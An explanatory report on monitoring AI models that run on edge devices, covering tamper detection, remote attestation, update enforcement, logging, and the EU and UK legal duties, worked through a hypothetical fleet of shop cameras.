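# Monitoring AI models that run on edge devices: tamper detection, updates and logs

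## What an operator loses when a model runs on the device

Edge AI means running a trained AI model on or near the device that produces the data, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and inference means running it on new input. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, gives as examples phones with built-in assistants, industrial gateways, vehicles and drones, smart sensors and medical diagnostic devices. A shop camera that counts customers also fits the definition. Organisations choose edge AI because answers arrive faster, less data crosses the network, sensitive data can stay where it was collected, and the device keeps working when the connection drops.

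Few edge devices work entirely without the cloud. In the usual hybrid arrangement, the model is trained centrally and runs locally, but the device still relies on remote servers for new model versions, coordination and help with requests it cannot handle. The servers also collect telemetry, the data the device sends back about its own state and behaviour. At each of these connections, someone can still check the device or refuse it something. Monitoring edge AI depends on using these connections well, because a provider loses most of what it can see and do in its own data centre when the model runs on a device.

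### What runs locally in 2026

Consumer devices now run substantial models. In June 2026, Apple announced five models, two of which run on its phones and computers. The smaller has 3 billion parameters and the larger has 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The other three run in data centres, the most capable on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured the 20-billion-parameter model on a Mac and found that any script on the machine can call it with a single command.

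In April, Google (2026) counted more than 140 million Android devices with its Gemini Nano model. One use is fraud detection during phone calls, which Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes as running entirely on the phone. Windows has a small language model called Phi Silica, and Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced a larger companion, Aion 1.0 Plan, with 14 billion parameters. Aion Plan can call other software and manage files on the PC without a server. Mistakes in managing files may be hard to undo, so monitoring matters more for this model than for one that only writes summaries.

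Owners can also install models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* covers 39 models that fit in 8 GB of memory and reports speeds measured on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra.

### The same request, served twice

When someone asks an assistant that runs in a data centre to summarise a letter, the text reaches the provider's server linked to the person's account. The provider can log the request and the answer, and pass both through filters that block harmful content. If engineers find a fault in the model, they can replace the file on their own machines overnight, which updates it for every user. The provider can also close an account that keeps asking for help with fraud.

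Now the same person summarises the same letter on a laptop with a local model.

The operator first loses the log of prompts and outputs. In its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft states that no prompts or outputs reach the company or any third party during inference, and it tells app developers not to record them without the user's informed consent. Within privacy law, developers may still monitor coarser information, namely response times, how often the content filter fires, and user complaints. Meta (2026) restricts data collection further in Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature in limited beta that looks for signs of fraud in messages from strangers. Meta receives only approximate counts of the warnings shown and of what users did about them, totalled over many people with random noise added to hide each individual's contribution. Meta could use these totals to detect that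 a new model version raises too many false alarms, but not that a particular phone runs an altered copy.

Content filters can still screen requests, but they run on the owner's machine. Simon found a separate safety process running beside Apple's main model, with two small models of 300 million parameters each that seem, judging by their names, to screen requests. On Windows, the app developer sets the thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft strongly recommends leaving the filter on but doesn't run it itself. On either system, anyone who gains enough control of the computer can try to change or bypass the filter.

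When a model runs on the device, the operator can no longer replace it overnight and has to plan a migration. On 13 November 2026 Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, set out Microsoft's plan to move Windows from Phi Silica to a successor and advised developers on preparing their apps. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026), gives late January 2027 as the expected date. It also reports that the new model has nearly 40 per cent fewer parameters and accepts nine times as much text, so developers have good reason to test their apps before the switch. Even for a routine update of the existing model, Microsoft publishes separate packages for PCs with Intel chips and PCs with Qualcomm chips, each for different versions of Windows. On PCs without a dedicated AI processor, the user can delete the model in the settings menu.

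Running a model on the device weakens the operator's ability to cut off a user more than any other control, because closing an account does not affect a file already on the user's disk. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, guidance from September 2026, says that disconnected devices cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud. The Phi Silica note therefore asks developers to build a kill switch, a setting that turns the feature off quickly if a safety problem appears. A remote switch works only while the app still connects and obeys the setting. Meta deliberately gave up some of its control. Its download server cannot tell which user is requesting the model, so Meta cannot send a surveillance version, or a corrected one, to a chosen person.

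The provider also loses the assurance that the model is running on the software it shipped. In a data centre this is rarely in doubt, because the provider installed the model and controls access to the machines. On someone else's device, the provider has to check that the software hasn't changed. Until it has confirmed this, it has no firm reason to believe that the filter is working or that the telemetry is true.

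### Whose device, whose model

Four parties are usually involved with an edge device. The model provider trains the model. The device maker builds the phone, camera or car and usually controls its low-level software. The deployer, such as a hospital or a chain of shops, puts the devices into use. The device owner is the person or organisation that physically holds the device. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, Apple trains models and builds the phones they run on, and a hospital often owns the scanners it deploys. The operator is whoever is responsible for a fleet of such devices, whether the provider, the maker or the deployer.

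The interests of model providers and device makers overlap only partly. A provider wants to keep its weights secret and learn about misuse, but it often has no control over the parts of the device that the maker controls. In August 2026, 9to5Google published the conditions that Android devices must meet for Google's Gemini Intelligence features, including at least 12 GB of memory, five operating-system upgrades and six years of quarterly security updates. Google can require device makers to make these commitments, but it relies on companies such as Samsung to keep them, and a maker pays for each later year of updates long after it has sold the phone.

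Deployers and device owners may resist updates or monitoring without any bad intent. A deployer mainly wants to keep its equipment running, and may consider an update that halts a production line worse than the flaw it fixes. It may also object to sending customers' data to the model provider. The owner may want privacy, or the freedom to change a device they paid for, and may be the person the monitoring is meant to cover.

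The owner may also have reason to distrust the operator. Meta's published threat model for the Scam Alert statistics includes its own employees among the possible attackers. Microsoft's guidance treats the risk as shared between provider and customer, but makes the customer responsible for establishing trust in the environment where the model runs. That division is sensible for a large firm with a security team, but a shop with six cameras would struggle to do the work.

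### The basic tools

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, the function Meta uses for Scam Alert, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing one parameter in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are the same, but not who made them.

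A digital signature fills that gap. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. Scam Alert shows the two tools working together:

1. Meta lists the hashes of the model's files in a manifest.
2. Cloudflare, an outside internet company, signs the hash of that manifest, and the signed entry goes onto a public ledger that allows additions but no deletions.
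3. The WhatsApp app, which carries Cloudflare's public keys inside it, checks the signature and the ledger entry.
4. The app downloads the model files, recomputes their hashes and refuses to load the model if anything fails to match.

The app also checks that the ledger entry is fresh, because an outdated model keeps its valid signature for ever.

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the app. Someone who has altered it can remove the check, and someone who has altered the operating system can interfere with the app. Secure boot addresses this problem by verifying software as the device starts. A small first program verifies the signature on the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The chain begins with the root of trust, a small part of the device, typically code and keys fixed in the chip, that everyone has to assume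 is correct because nothing beneath it can check it. Secure boot examines software only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the running system later may do so without changing anything the chain verifies.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the device, including its operating system. It can hold a secret key, or in some designs parts of a model, and protect them even if an attacker controls the operating system. Remote attestation lets a device prove to a remote party what hardware and software it is running. In outline, the device sends measurements of its software, signed with a key held in hardware, and the remote party compares them with approved values. This avoids relying on a device that may be compromised to judge its own state.

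Scam Alert uses both, but in the opposite direction from most edge monitoring. The phone checks evidence from a TEE on the server and sends counts only if that evidence matches the public record. An operator who monitors a fleet needs the server to verify each device instead. This is harder because an attacker may have physical possession of the device, whereas the server is normally in a guarded building.

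Passing these checks provides only limited assurance. Microsoft's guidance separates trust in the system from trust in what the system loads, because an approved system can load a poisoned model and a genuine model can run on a compromised system. Similarly, a signature on a model is evidence of where the file came from, not of whether the model behaves well.

### Three grades of adversary

How much these tools are worth depends on who is attacking, and the useful way to grade attackers is by the access they have.

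A network attacker can reach the device only through its connections, and may intercept traffic, impersonate an update server or look for a flaw in a service the device exposes. Encryption and signature checks are strong defences here if the software performing them is sound.

An operating-system attacker controls the device's main software, either through malware or because the owner has unlocked the device. Ordinary monitoring programs run under that software, so their reports become unreliable. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with privileged software access can copy the complete model from storage. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed largely to withstand this attacker.

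Every device owner, and any thief, has the physical access needed for a hardware attack. They can open the device, attach instruments to it and take as long as they need. Meta acknowledges that the guarantees of trusted execution environments (TEEs) "are not absolute" against physical interference, even in data centres, where outsiders normally have no access to the machines.

The categories in the list overlap. A network attacker who finds a serious flaw may become an operating-system attacker within minutes. Tsiatsikas and colleagues classify attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or electromagnetic emissions as physical, but some of these attacks need only a program running on the same device.

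Other attacks need no access to the device's software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of a pattern placed in a camera's view that misleads the vision system. Hash and signature checks still pass during such an attack. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, covering 17 studies of attacks on on-device inference and 44 of defences, suggests that research has neglected this problem. Roughly a third of the attack studies concerned deceptive inputs, but none of the defence studies addressed them, while half of the defences guarded against theft of the model. The gap is probably real but may be smaller than it looks, because the search terms for defences included "obfuscation" and "model protection" but no equivalent term for robustness to deceptive inputs.

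### The work that remains

Because the controls an operator has in a data centre are missing or weaker on a device, the operator has three jobs. The first is to detect tampering, which means checking more than the model file. The Canadian Centre describes someone raising the trigger for an industrial alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch, which could be deadly even though it changes no model parameters. The second is to enforce updates by getting each new version onto the devices and tracking which ones still lack it. The third is to log behaviour. The Canadian Centre recommends recording data such as the number of inferences, the model's confidence levels and the actions it took, and storing the records on the device until a connection is available.

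Tamper detection, updates and logs depend on one another. A device under an attacker's control can report an update it never installed or send a fabricated log. A device that passes every integrity check and runs the newest model can still misread the pattern in front of its camera, and the operator will learn of the error only from a record of what the model did.

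## Deciding what to monitor and who must do it

An operator must know a device exists before it can check the device, update it or collect its logs, so the work starts with an inventory. AI is hard to inventory because it often comes inside products bought for another purpose. For example, a shop that replaces its security cameras may acquire a vision model without having chosen one. In its July 2026 guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore asks organisations to look for any form of AI on their edge systems, including simple if-then rules and features that may not be obvious.

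The organisation records what each system does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects a physical process, whether staff could take over by hand, and how much it depends on a cloud service or a gateway. The organisation also lists the system's hardware, firmware (the low-level software stored in the device), operating system, model, software libraries, datasets and configuration files. For a camera that runs a language model, the configuration includes the written instructions the model follows.

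### Sorting devices by harm

The Canadian Centre sorts systems into three tiers (safety-critical, business-critical and operational) so that organisations can protect the most important ones first. It gives no criteria for placing a system in a tier. A controller that opens a pressure valve is plainly safety-critical, but a shop camera's tier is harder to decide because it depends on what the shop uses the camera for. The guidance closes with four questions to ask about a single device. The table gives invented but realistic answers for one camera in two uses.

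| Question | Camera counts customers | Camera matches faces to a watch list |
|---|---|---|
| What does it decide by itself? | When to call staff to a till | When to alert a guard about a person |
| What inputs influence the decision? | Images, written instructions | Images, instructions, the watch list |
| What happens if it fails or an attacker controls it? | Long queues; a foothold in the shop's network | A guard stops the wrong person; a thief obtains face data |
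| What is the fallback? | Staff look at the queue | The guard compares the faces |

The counting camera belongs in the operational tier. The face-matching camera fits none of the three tiers well, because its most likely serious failure is treating a customer unjustly, which may not injure anyone or interrupt the business. An operator that adopts the Canadian tiers should probably treat harm to people's rights as a reason to move a system to a higher tier, especially in Europe, where the law does the same.

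Assessing devices one at a time also misses the damage when many fail together. A single camera that miscounts is a nuisance, but a faulty update that makes every camera in a chain miscount at once could cause a serious loss. The tier should therefore reflect the largest group of devices that share a model, an update channel or a secret key.

### Naming the adversary and choosing the facts

The Canadian guidance covers threats ranging from stolen devices to deceptive inputs, but it does not rank attackers by the access they have, so the operator has to do this for each use. For the counting camera, the most likely attacker works over the network and wants control of many cheap computers at once. They would gain little by opening up one camera, unless it held a secret that also worked on the others. Physical attack matters more for the face-matching camera because its watch list is worth stealing.

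The device owner's motive to tamper with records also depends on what the device is used for. A shop has little reason to forge a customer count, but it may have a strong reason to delete the record after its guard has stopped the wrong person.

Once the operator knows whom it is guarding against, it can decide which facts it must be able to learn from a distance. A fact is worth collecting if it would change what the operator does next. For the shop cameras, five facts pass this test:

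- the camera's identity and its last contact, which tell the operator whether it has gone missing
- the versions of its software, model and configuration, which determine whether it needs an update
- evidence that the version report is true
- the condition of the lens and sensor, which may call for a visit
- how often the model runs, fails or gives unusual answers, which may justify an investigation

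The Canadian Centre suggests much the same set of facts to security specialists. It asks less of small organisations, which can start with alerts for changed versions or hashes and for sudden rises in errors, using a third-party monitoring service. An operator can collect all five facts without customers' images leaving the shop. If it also wants images, perhaps to investigate complaints, it needs a separate justification for collecting them.

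### Which legal duties apply, and when

The law requires some monitoring. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, the provider is the party that develops a system and sells it under its own name. For a shop camera, the provider is usually the camera maker, even if another company trained the model. The shop is the deployer. The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 regulate the device as a product.

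| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19: keeping logs | Provider | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26: monitoring use, keeping logs | Deployer | Same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73: monitoring after sale, incident reports | Mainly provider | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice the dates above |
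| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: updates and support period | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
| UK Act: publishing the support period | Manufacturer | 29 April 2024 |

In July 2026, the European Union set new dates for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and some national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. A maker designing its logging today therefore has no official logging standard that would give it a presumption of compliance.

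The July regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since August 2026. However, they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The two articles therefore probably have no practical effect before then.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale, or it may have a use listed in an annex to the AI Act. These uses include remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the management of workers, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview. Counting customers is not on the list, but identifying known shoplifters by their faces very likely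 is, and a shop that used its cameras to rate its cashiers could also be covered. A chain could therefore make an unregulated camera high-risk by changing what it uses the model for.

Under the July regulation, the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the provider's duties on logging, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, so a factory running an AI-controlled robot may have no equivalent duty.

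Many devices will not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements for years because the Act exempts existing designs until they change significantly. For example, a maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a face-matching camera in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

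It is unclear whether sending a new model to the cameras would count as such a change. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as roughly the same as a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider's first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. But an exempt camera never went through that assessment. A cautious maker might hold back a better model to keep the exemption, even though these devices depend on updates to stay safe.

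### Who controls a log on someone else's device

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A face-matching camera's log will therefore hold images of customers, which makes the log itself sensitive.

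The duty to keep logs is separate from the duty to make a system able to record them. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same minimum period and condition for deployers. Data-protection law can change the period.

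The condition rarely causes difficulty in a data centre, but it can for a log on a customer's camera. Suppose a shop's camera encrypts its log with a key that only the maker holds. The shop can't read the log, and the maker can't reach it when the camera is offline. The shop can also destroy the log by resetting the camera or throwing it away.

Control most naturally means the power to preserve or delete. On that meaning, the shop controls the log on any camera it can wipe, and the maker also controls it if the maker's software determines when old entries are overwritten. Both would then have to keep the log. If the camera overwrote it after 30 days, the maker would be in breach, and the shop probably would be too if it could have exported the log in time. If the camera sends the maker a copy each night, the maker clearly controls that copy, but the shop may have no way to obtain it.

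datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on a German data-protection site, reaches a similar division. It has the provider building the logging function and the deployer keeping the logs in practice, with each responsible for the logs it controls. This works for a shop that knows it has a log and can export it. It works badly if the maker supplies a sealed box.

The gap is widest on private phones. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the deployer's duties, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A high-risk app, such as one that infers emotions from a voice, might give its provider no access to anything on the phone. The app must be able to record events, but the phone's owner has no duty to keep the records, and the provider can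 plausibly argue that it doesn't control them. A provider could therefore reduce its obligations under Article 19 by designing the app to send it no data.

Article 72 limits that strategy. A provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. A provider that has arranged to learn nothing would struggle to meet this duty. But the data may come from deployers or other sources, and the article does not specify logs, so a provider might try to comply using laboratory tests, customer complaints and reports from a few willing shops. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which may settle how much evidence from real devices the Commission expects.

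Official guidance on what "control" means may also come late. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in June 2026 that the Commission's draft guidelines dealt only with classification, and that guidance on the duties would follow. Until then, the maker and the shop would benefit from agreeing in writing on who keeps the log, where the copies are, how the shop can get them, and what happens to the log when a camera breaks or is taken out of use.

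### Incidents and the evidence they leave

The deployer, here the shop, has to act first when something goes wrong. If the shop has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. The shop therefore needs a way to switch the model off without waiting for the provider.

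The provider must then report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Reports normally go to the national authority, but they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Exceptions to this include regulated products such as medical devices.

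If a camera is offline when an incident happens, the operator may not hear of it until days later. The time limit runs from awareness of the incident, so a slow connection does not by itself put the provider in breach. But the authorities could learn of a fault long after other cameras have started to show it.

The same article requires the provider, when investigating, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. On an edge device, the usual first response to suspected tampering is to reinstall the software, which may erase the best evidence of what went wrong. An automatic update could also erase it by accident. An operator of high-risk devices therefore needs to be able to withhold updates from one camera and preserve its contents while patching the rest of the fleet.

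### Duties on the maker of the device

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies whether or not the AI is high-risk. It covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network, though not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting their products, including products already on the market before that date. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the notification for an incident.

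The manufacturer's remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, it must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years after sale, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Where suitable, updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. The support duty covers the product's components, which presumably include the model. It is less clear whether a pattern that fools the camera counts as a vulnerability the manufacturer must fix.

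The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to protect their programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. A shop owner who replaces the model has authorised the change, so this requirement gives an operator little help against the device owner. Under the July regulation, a high-risk system that fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

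The UK law requires much less, but its duties have applied since April 2024. A manufacturer of consumer connectable products may not ship them with a shared default password, must publish a contact for reporting security problems, and must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period. Manufacturers must notify the regulator if they discover they have broken these rules, but they have no general duty to report attacks on their products. The law covers cameras sold to businesses only if the maker also offers the identical product to consumers, so it would not cover a camera made solely for shops.

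### An invented fleet to calculate with

The figures below are invented and describe no real company. They give later calculations a common basis.

A camera maker operates 100,000 cameras owned by the shops that use them. Each runs a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A typical request is to count the people in a queue or report an empty shelf. Each camera handles 200 requests a day, and on any given day the operator can't reach 3 per cent of the cameras.

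The fleet therefore handles 20 million requests a day, and 3,000 cameras are out of contact. If each request produces one log entry, a camera accumulates 36,600 entries in six months (183 days) and the fleet accumulates 3.66 billion. Counting queues is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act would not require the operator to keep these logs. It would require this if the shops added face matching and the exemption for existing designs did not apply.

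The 3 per cent figure does not show whether the same cameras are missing each day. If every camera had an independent 3 per cent chance of being unreachable, only about 90 would be missing two days running, and about three would be missing three days running. The operator could wait for the missing cameras to reconnect. At the other extreme, the same 3,000 cameras might be missing every day because shops have closed, unplugged them or blocked their connections. Waiting would then not help, and the operator could neither check nor replace the software on those cameras.

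## Checking remotely what software a device runs

On a typical day, the hypothetical camera maker can reach 97,000 of its 100,000 cameras, and each of those will report its software version on request. Remote attestation lets the maker check whether those reports are accurate.

Much of the vocabulary of remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334, defines the roles in an attestation and leaves the message formats to other documents. The attester is the device that has to prove its state. The verifier judges the attester's evidence, and the relying party is the service that acts on the verdict, such as a server that issues credentials. The verifier also needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for the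 hardware, and a reference value provider to supply the measurements that approved software should produce. The camera is the attester, and its maker would probably fill all the other roles.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a camera restarts at six in the morning and at nine needs credentials to upload its customer counts.

1. At six, code fixed in the chip hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it. Each program measures the next one before passing on control, so an altered program cannot supply a clean measurement of itself.
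2. At nine, the camera requests credentials and the verifier replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. An attacker who recorded a good answer last week cannot reuse it, because that answer contains a different number.
3. The camera signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key. The key must be out of the operating system's reach, or malware could invent measurements and sign them.
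4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's endorsement. This rejects a program on a laptop that imitates a camera, or a thousand cameras.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. This exposes a genuine camera with altered software. It also exposes outdated software if the operator has withdrawn the old values.
6. The verifier signs a verdict, and the credential server applies its own rules to it. A camera with old software might get access to the update server and nothing else. A camera that fails gets no credentials, so the check has an effect even if nobody reads the alerts.

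Unlike secure boot, measurement lets any software start but keeps a record that the software cannot erase. On most PCs the record sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the rule for adding a measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

If the register starts at 0 and the bootloader's measurement is b, the register then holds r₁ = H(0 ‖ b), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. An approved operating system with measurement k changes it to r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ k). A malicious operating system has a different measurement, so the register holds a different value by the time the malicious code runs. That code can add further measurements, but it has no practical way to get back to r₂. Restarting the machine clears the register but also repeats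 the measurements.

As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM takes no measurements itself and depends on other software to supply them. An attacker who controls the first program to run can therefore supply false measurements, which is why that program belongs to the root of trust.

Remote attestation depends as much on the nonce, the random value a verifier sends with each request, as on the signature. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a flaw in Keylime, an open-source attestation system for machines with TPMs. Keylime's verifier used a fixed nonce instead of a random one, so an attacker with administrator access to a monitored machine could store valid answers and send them later. The signatures on those answers were genuine but no longer showed when the machine had produced them.

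A verifier must also check who owns the device. An endorsement may cover every camera of a given model, including thousands that belong to other companies. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of an employer that wants only its own laptops on its network, even if other people's laptops are healthy. The camera maker therefore has to match each attestation key to an entry in its inventory.

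A verdict can reach a service in two ways. In the passport model, the camera obtains a signed verdict from the verifier and presents it to each service it uses. In the background-check model, the camera gives its evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier for a verdict. The passport model suits routine uploads because one check covers many connections, and the camera can keep using a valid verdict during a brief verifier outage. The background-check model suits rarer and more sensitive requests, such as releasing the key to an encrypted model, because the service gets a new verdict each time. However, the service also handles the evidence, and evidence that a device runs weak firmware would help an attacker choose a target.

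### What a pass means on phones, PCs and small devices

Most operators use ready-made tools for much of this work. On Android phones, Google places a key in protected hardware, and an app can use Android key attestation to obtain a signed record of the phone's start-up state. Any developer can verify that record against Google's public certificate. Developers who don't want to do this themselves can use Google's Play Integrity service, which returns a verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of device verdict. The table compares these with the alternatives on other hardware.

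| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity, basic | A physical Android device with key attestation took part | Whether its system is intact, and whether it is acting for another device |
| Play Integrity, device | The phone started a certified manufacturer's version of Android with a locked bootloader | How old its security updates are |
| Play Integrity, strong | The same, with security updates from the last year | Whether it has the latest updates |
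| Apple App Attest | A genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device holds the signing key | Whether the operating system is intact |
| TPM on a PC | The chip signed these start-up measurements | Whether the measurements are acceptable, which the operator decides |
| Small device | Depends on how well the hardware isolates the key | Often, whether malware could reach the key |

A phone with an eleven-month-old update still passes the "strong" verdict, so the name overstates the assurance it gives. Google estimated that strong verdicts fell by about 14.5 per cent when it added the update requirement in May 2025. The requirement does not apply to Android 12 and earlier, so an operator with a mixed fleet has to check each device's Android version alongside its verdict.

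When hardware signals are unavailable, Play Integrity can issue a temporary device verdict based on other signals. It doesn't block anything itself, so each operator decides what to do when a check fails. Microsoft announced that Intune, its service for managing company devices, would enforce the stricter definition of "strong" by 30 September 2025.

A verdict can be missing for reasons other than tampering. After the May changes, Android Enterprise, Google's programme for business devices, warned that phones enrolled by QR code and some other methods might not recognise the management app as coming from Google Play. The app would then receive no verdicts, and an operator that treated a missing verdict as an attack could have locked out its own staff. Google responded by changing its policy for verified management apps.

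Google's default quota is 10,000 requests a day, so an operator with 100,000 phones could check each one only once every ten days. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher quota.

Apple's App Attest gives the operator less information about the device than Google's service does. The app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The app then signs its requests with that key. App Attest does not certify that the operating system is intact, so a compromised iPhone may still pass. Neither Apple's service nor Google's verifies a model file that the app downloads separately, so that file needs a separate check.

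A TPM leaves more of the work to the operator. It returns signed register values but doesn't check them, so the operator must know which values are good for every approved combination of firmware and software. Each firmware update can change the list of good values. The chip itself is cheap. Hsu and colleagues quote 0.20 to 0.80 US dollars per chip for an order of 4,000. At that price, chips for the camera fleet would cost between 20,000 and 80,000 dollars. But the quote is for a different Infineon chip than the TPM they tested, and it excludes installation and staff.

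Many small devices have no such chip. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker may have no protection for its key beyond a sturdy case. Some researchers have tried to do without a protected key by timing the device's answer, on the theory that malware needs extra time to hide itself. This requires the verifier to know exactly how long an uninfected device takes to answer, which is unrealistic across the internet. Hybrid designs add just enough protected hardware to guard a key and the code that takes the measurements.

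A shop could also let a more capable gateway collect evidence from simpler cameras and send it on. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device. The gateway cannot make weak evidence from the cameras stronger.

### Access that expires

A passed check covers a device only up to that moment, so an operator should hesitate to give the device permanent access. Microsoft advised in September 2026 that organisations treat the release of model weights, keys and data as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. It also recommends binding credentials to the approved software and to a limited set of actions, so that a thief who copies them gains less.

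The lease length determines both the verifier's workload and how long a compromised camera keeps its access. The figures below assume that the cameras spread their renewals and requests evenly over the day and renew only when a lease runs out.

| | 24-hour lease | 1-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Average checks per second for 100,000 cameras | 1.2 | 28 |
| Longest time an altered camera keeps its credentials | 24 hours | 1 hour |
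| Requests it could handle in that time | 200 | about 8 |
| Cameras that lose access if the verifier fails for an hour | about 4,200 | all 100,000 |

The longest time applies when someone alters a camera just after it passes a check. If alterations happen at random moments, the average time is half as long. Neither figure limits what an attacker can do with anything already released to the camera. For example, an attacker who copies a decrypted model in the first minute still has it after the lease ends.

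The workload in the hourly column is modest, but operators should be cautious about hourly leases because, as the last row shows, a one-hour fault at the verifier causes a fault in every shop. Bursts also matter more than the average load. If all the shops switch on their cameras within the same ten minutes, the verifier must handle 167 checks a second, however long the lease is.

The 3,000 cameras that the operator can't reach on a given day can't renew their leases. Some may be in honest shops with poor connections. For disconnected sites, Microsoft recommends local verification, and it advises organisations to postpone risky operations or check again before allowing them. A camera with an expired lease might continue to count customers but stop matching faces. This works only if something on the device still enforces the rule, and an attacker who controls the camera will try to remove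 that enforcement.

How long a lease should last therefore depends on what the credentials give access to. A day is probably short enough for uploading queue counts, but an hour, or a fresh check for each request, is easier to justify for access to a watch list of faces.

### Checking many devices at once

Hsu and colleagues propose a way to attest a large group together. Their system, ESAU, arranges the devices in a tree. Each device uses a secret key to compute a short tag over the hash of its firmware and the nonces for that round. A device combines its own tag with those from the devices below it, using exclusive-or, an operation that merges two strings of bits into one of the same length:

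combined tag = tag₁ ⊕ tag₂ ⊕ … ⊕ tagₙ

The server receives the firmware hashes and one combined tag. It has the devices' keys, so it can compute the expected tag and compare it with the one it received. ESAU also prevents the cloud service that runs the check from accessing the devices without their owner's permission.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small inexpensive computer, one attestation took about 0.53 seconds, nearly all of it spent on TPM operations. Hsu and colleagues used this measurement to simulate attestation across 100,000 devices. Attesting all of them took 3.2 seconds when each device passed requests to two others, and 1.7 seconds when each passed them to eight.

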